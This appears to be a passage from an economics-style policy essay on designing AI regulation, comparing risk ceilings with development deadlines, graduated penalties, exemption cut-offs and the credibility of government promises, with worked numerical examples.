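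The EU's AI Act has a small safe harbour in its regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a system under officials' supervision and avoid fines if it follows their guidance in good faith. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) treats the sandboxes as one way the Act lets regulators learn. Winter and Bullock suggest a safe harbour from antitrust law for developers that share approved kinds of safety information with one another.

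Lawmakers who want to exempt existing data centres can set the cut-off at the day they publish the bill, so that nobody earns an exemption by building during the debate. The developer in the example rushes only if it thinks the chance of exemption is above 35%. If the legislature used publication-day cut-offs at least two times in three, the chance would stay below that. The developer would then wait for the vote, unless it heard about the bill early enough to build before publication.

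Penalties that grow with the shortfall remove the sharp drop in the vague-standards example. Suppose the firm pays 2 for each unit by which it falls short, instead of a flat 40. It then chooses a safety level of 50 whether the standard is exactly 50, somewhere from 40 to 60, or somewhere from 25 to 75. At that level, one more unit of safety costs 1 and has an even chance of saving 2. A penalty that rises in small steps has nearly the same effect. But the firm also no longer leaves a safety margin, so a government worried about catastrophe might keep one very large penalty for the worst failures.

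When officials publish their reasons for an order against one firm, other firms can learn from it. After June 2026, a developer lost less on average by releasing a model without asking officials than by asking first, unless the chance of a shutdown was above about 63%. Suppose one developer's chance is 90% and another's is 10%, but neither knows which it is. Each estimates its chance at 50% and releases its model, and they lose an average of 9.5 days of sales. If published reasons let each developer work out its own risk, the riskier one asks first and loses 12 days, the other releases and loses an average of 1.9, and the average across the two falls to about 7. Officials may have to leave out details that would help attackers.

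### Fix the risk or fix the date?

Even a well-designed rule leaves something uncertain, and a government can choose what. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways to limit pollution when the regulator doesn't know what it costs to cut. A tax fixes the price of polluting and leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. In Weitzman's simplest case, the advantage of the tax is

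σ² × (C − B) / (2C²)

where σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of each further cut, C is how steeply that cost rises, and B is how steeply the benefit falls. The cap is better when B is larger than C, as it is when a little extra pollution does much more damage.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to AI, where the unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. A risk ceiling caps the monthly chance of catastrophe. A development deadline sets the latest date by which a developer must reach each level of capability, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake it. As in Gan's race model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and the deadline allows a year's delay, so development can last up to 30 months.

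Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even if developers put all their computing power into safety, reducing the danger that far would take at least

ln(57) / (0.236 × a) months,

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly progress in the scenario and a is the productivity of safety research, with 1 as Gan's central value. At that value the answer is about 17 months. If a is below 0.57, it is more than 30 months, so no rule can keep both promises.

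Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research, a, is at least 0.69. Developers spend a year on safety research alone, then follow their original development path. Because computing power quadruples during that year, development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers get no service for 30 months. If the government can rule out any productivity below 1, a pause of only 7.5 months is enough, and customers lose about 4% of the value of five years' service. Better evidence about safety research therefore reduces the loss from keeping the promises, which strengthens the case for building testing capacity early.

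The government may be unable to keep both its ceiling on risk and its completion date. Keeping the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If the government instead fixes the shares of computing power for safety and customers, development always ends at month 30, but the risk varies. If safety research achieved nothing, the fixed shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers would spend longer running dangerous models.

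A developer with long compute contracts could plan more easily around fixed shares, because it would know when each model was due. By Weitzman's reasoning, the government should still prefer a ceiling if danger rises steeply above it, and fixed dates if falling behind a rival would be worse. The comparison with Weitzman is loose because neither of Gan's rules is a tax. Gan also assumes that firms obey and that assessors can measure the risk. If half of what researchers learn stops applying as models improve, the safety-first plan needs a productivity above 1.

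### Wrong rules and doubtful promises

A rule can be clear and still be wrong. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Firms would have known whom the law covered, but it would have missed one of the most important new models.

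Companies can also capture a clear rule by helping to write it. If the industry persuaded officials to set the safe harbour at 35, the firm that had chosen 60 would drop to 35 and avoid penalties.

Lawmakers can plan to update a rule, but then firms have to trust whoever updates it. The data-centre developer builds before the vote only if it puts the chance of the strict rule below about 12%, so it would have to be more than about 88% sure that a government would keep a promise not to adopt that rule. Governments often can't give firms that much certainty. The Biden administration's reporting rule was abandoned after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Giving a regulator political independence is one of the usual ways to make a policy outlast an election, but a reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a short version of the essay, pointed out that in June the Supreme Court ended the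 independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which had often acted as the technology regulator.

A government could back its promise with money by agreeing to pay the developer about $3.5 billion if the strict rule passed. The developer would then do as well by building now as by waiting. But the cost would discourage lawmakers from passing the rule even if the public needed it.

Fixed promises are harder to believe when technology changes fast, because the government may later have good reason to break them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon. In their model, a firm and a regulator learn about a technology by using it more and by letting time pass, and nobody can undo an expansion. The best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts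 as it learns. Among the rules that protect equally well whatever the firm knows or wants, this is the only one the regulator would follow without being bound to it.

A developer under such a cap would still have to guess the next limit, but it could base much of the guess on its own test results instead of on politics. However, the regulator's goals stay the same throughout the model, while a new administration may have different goals from the last one.
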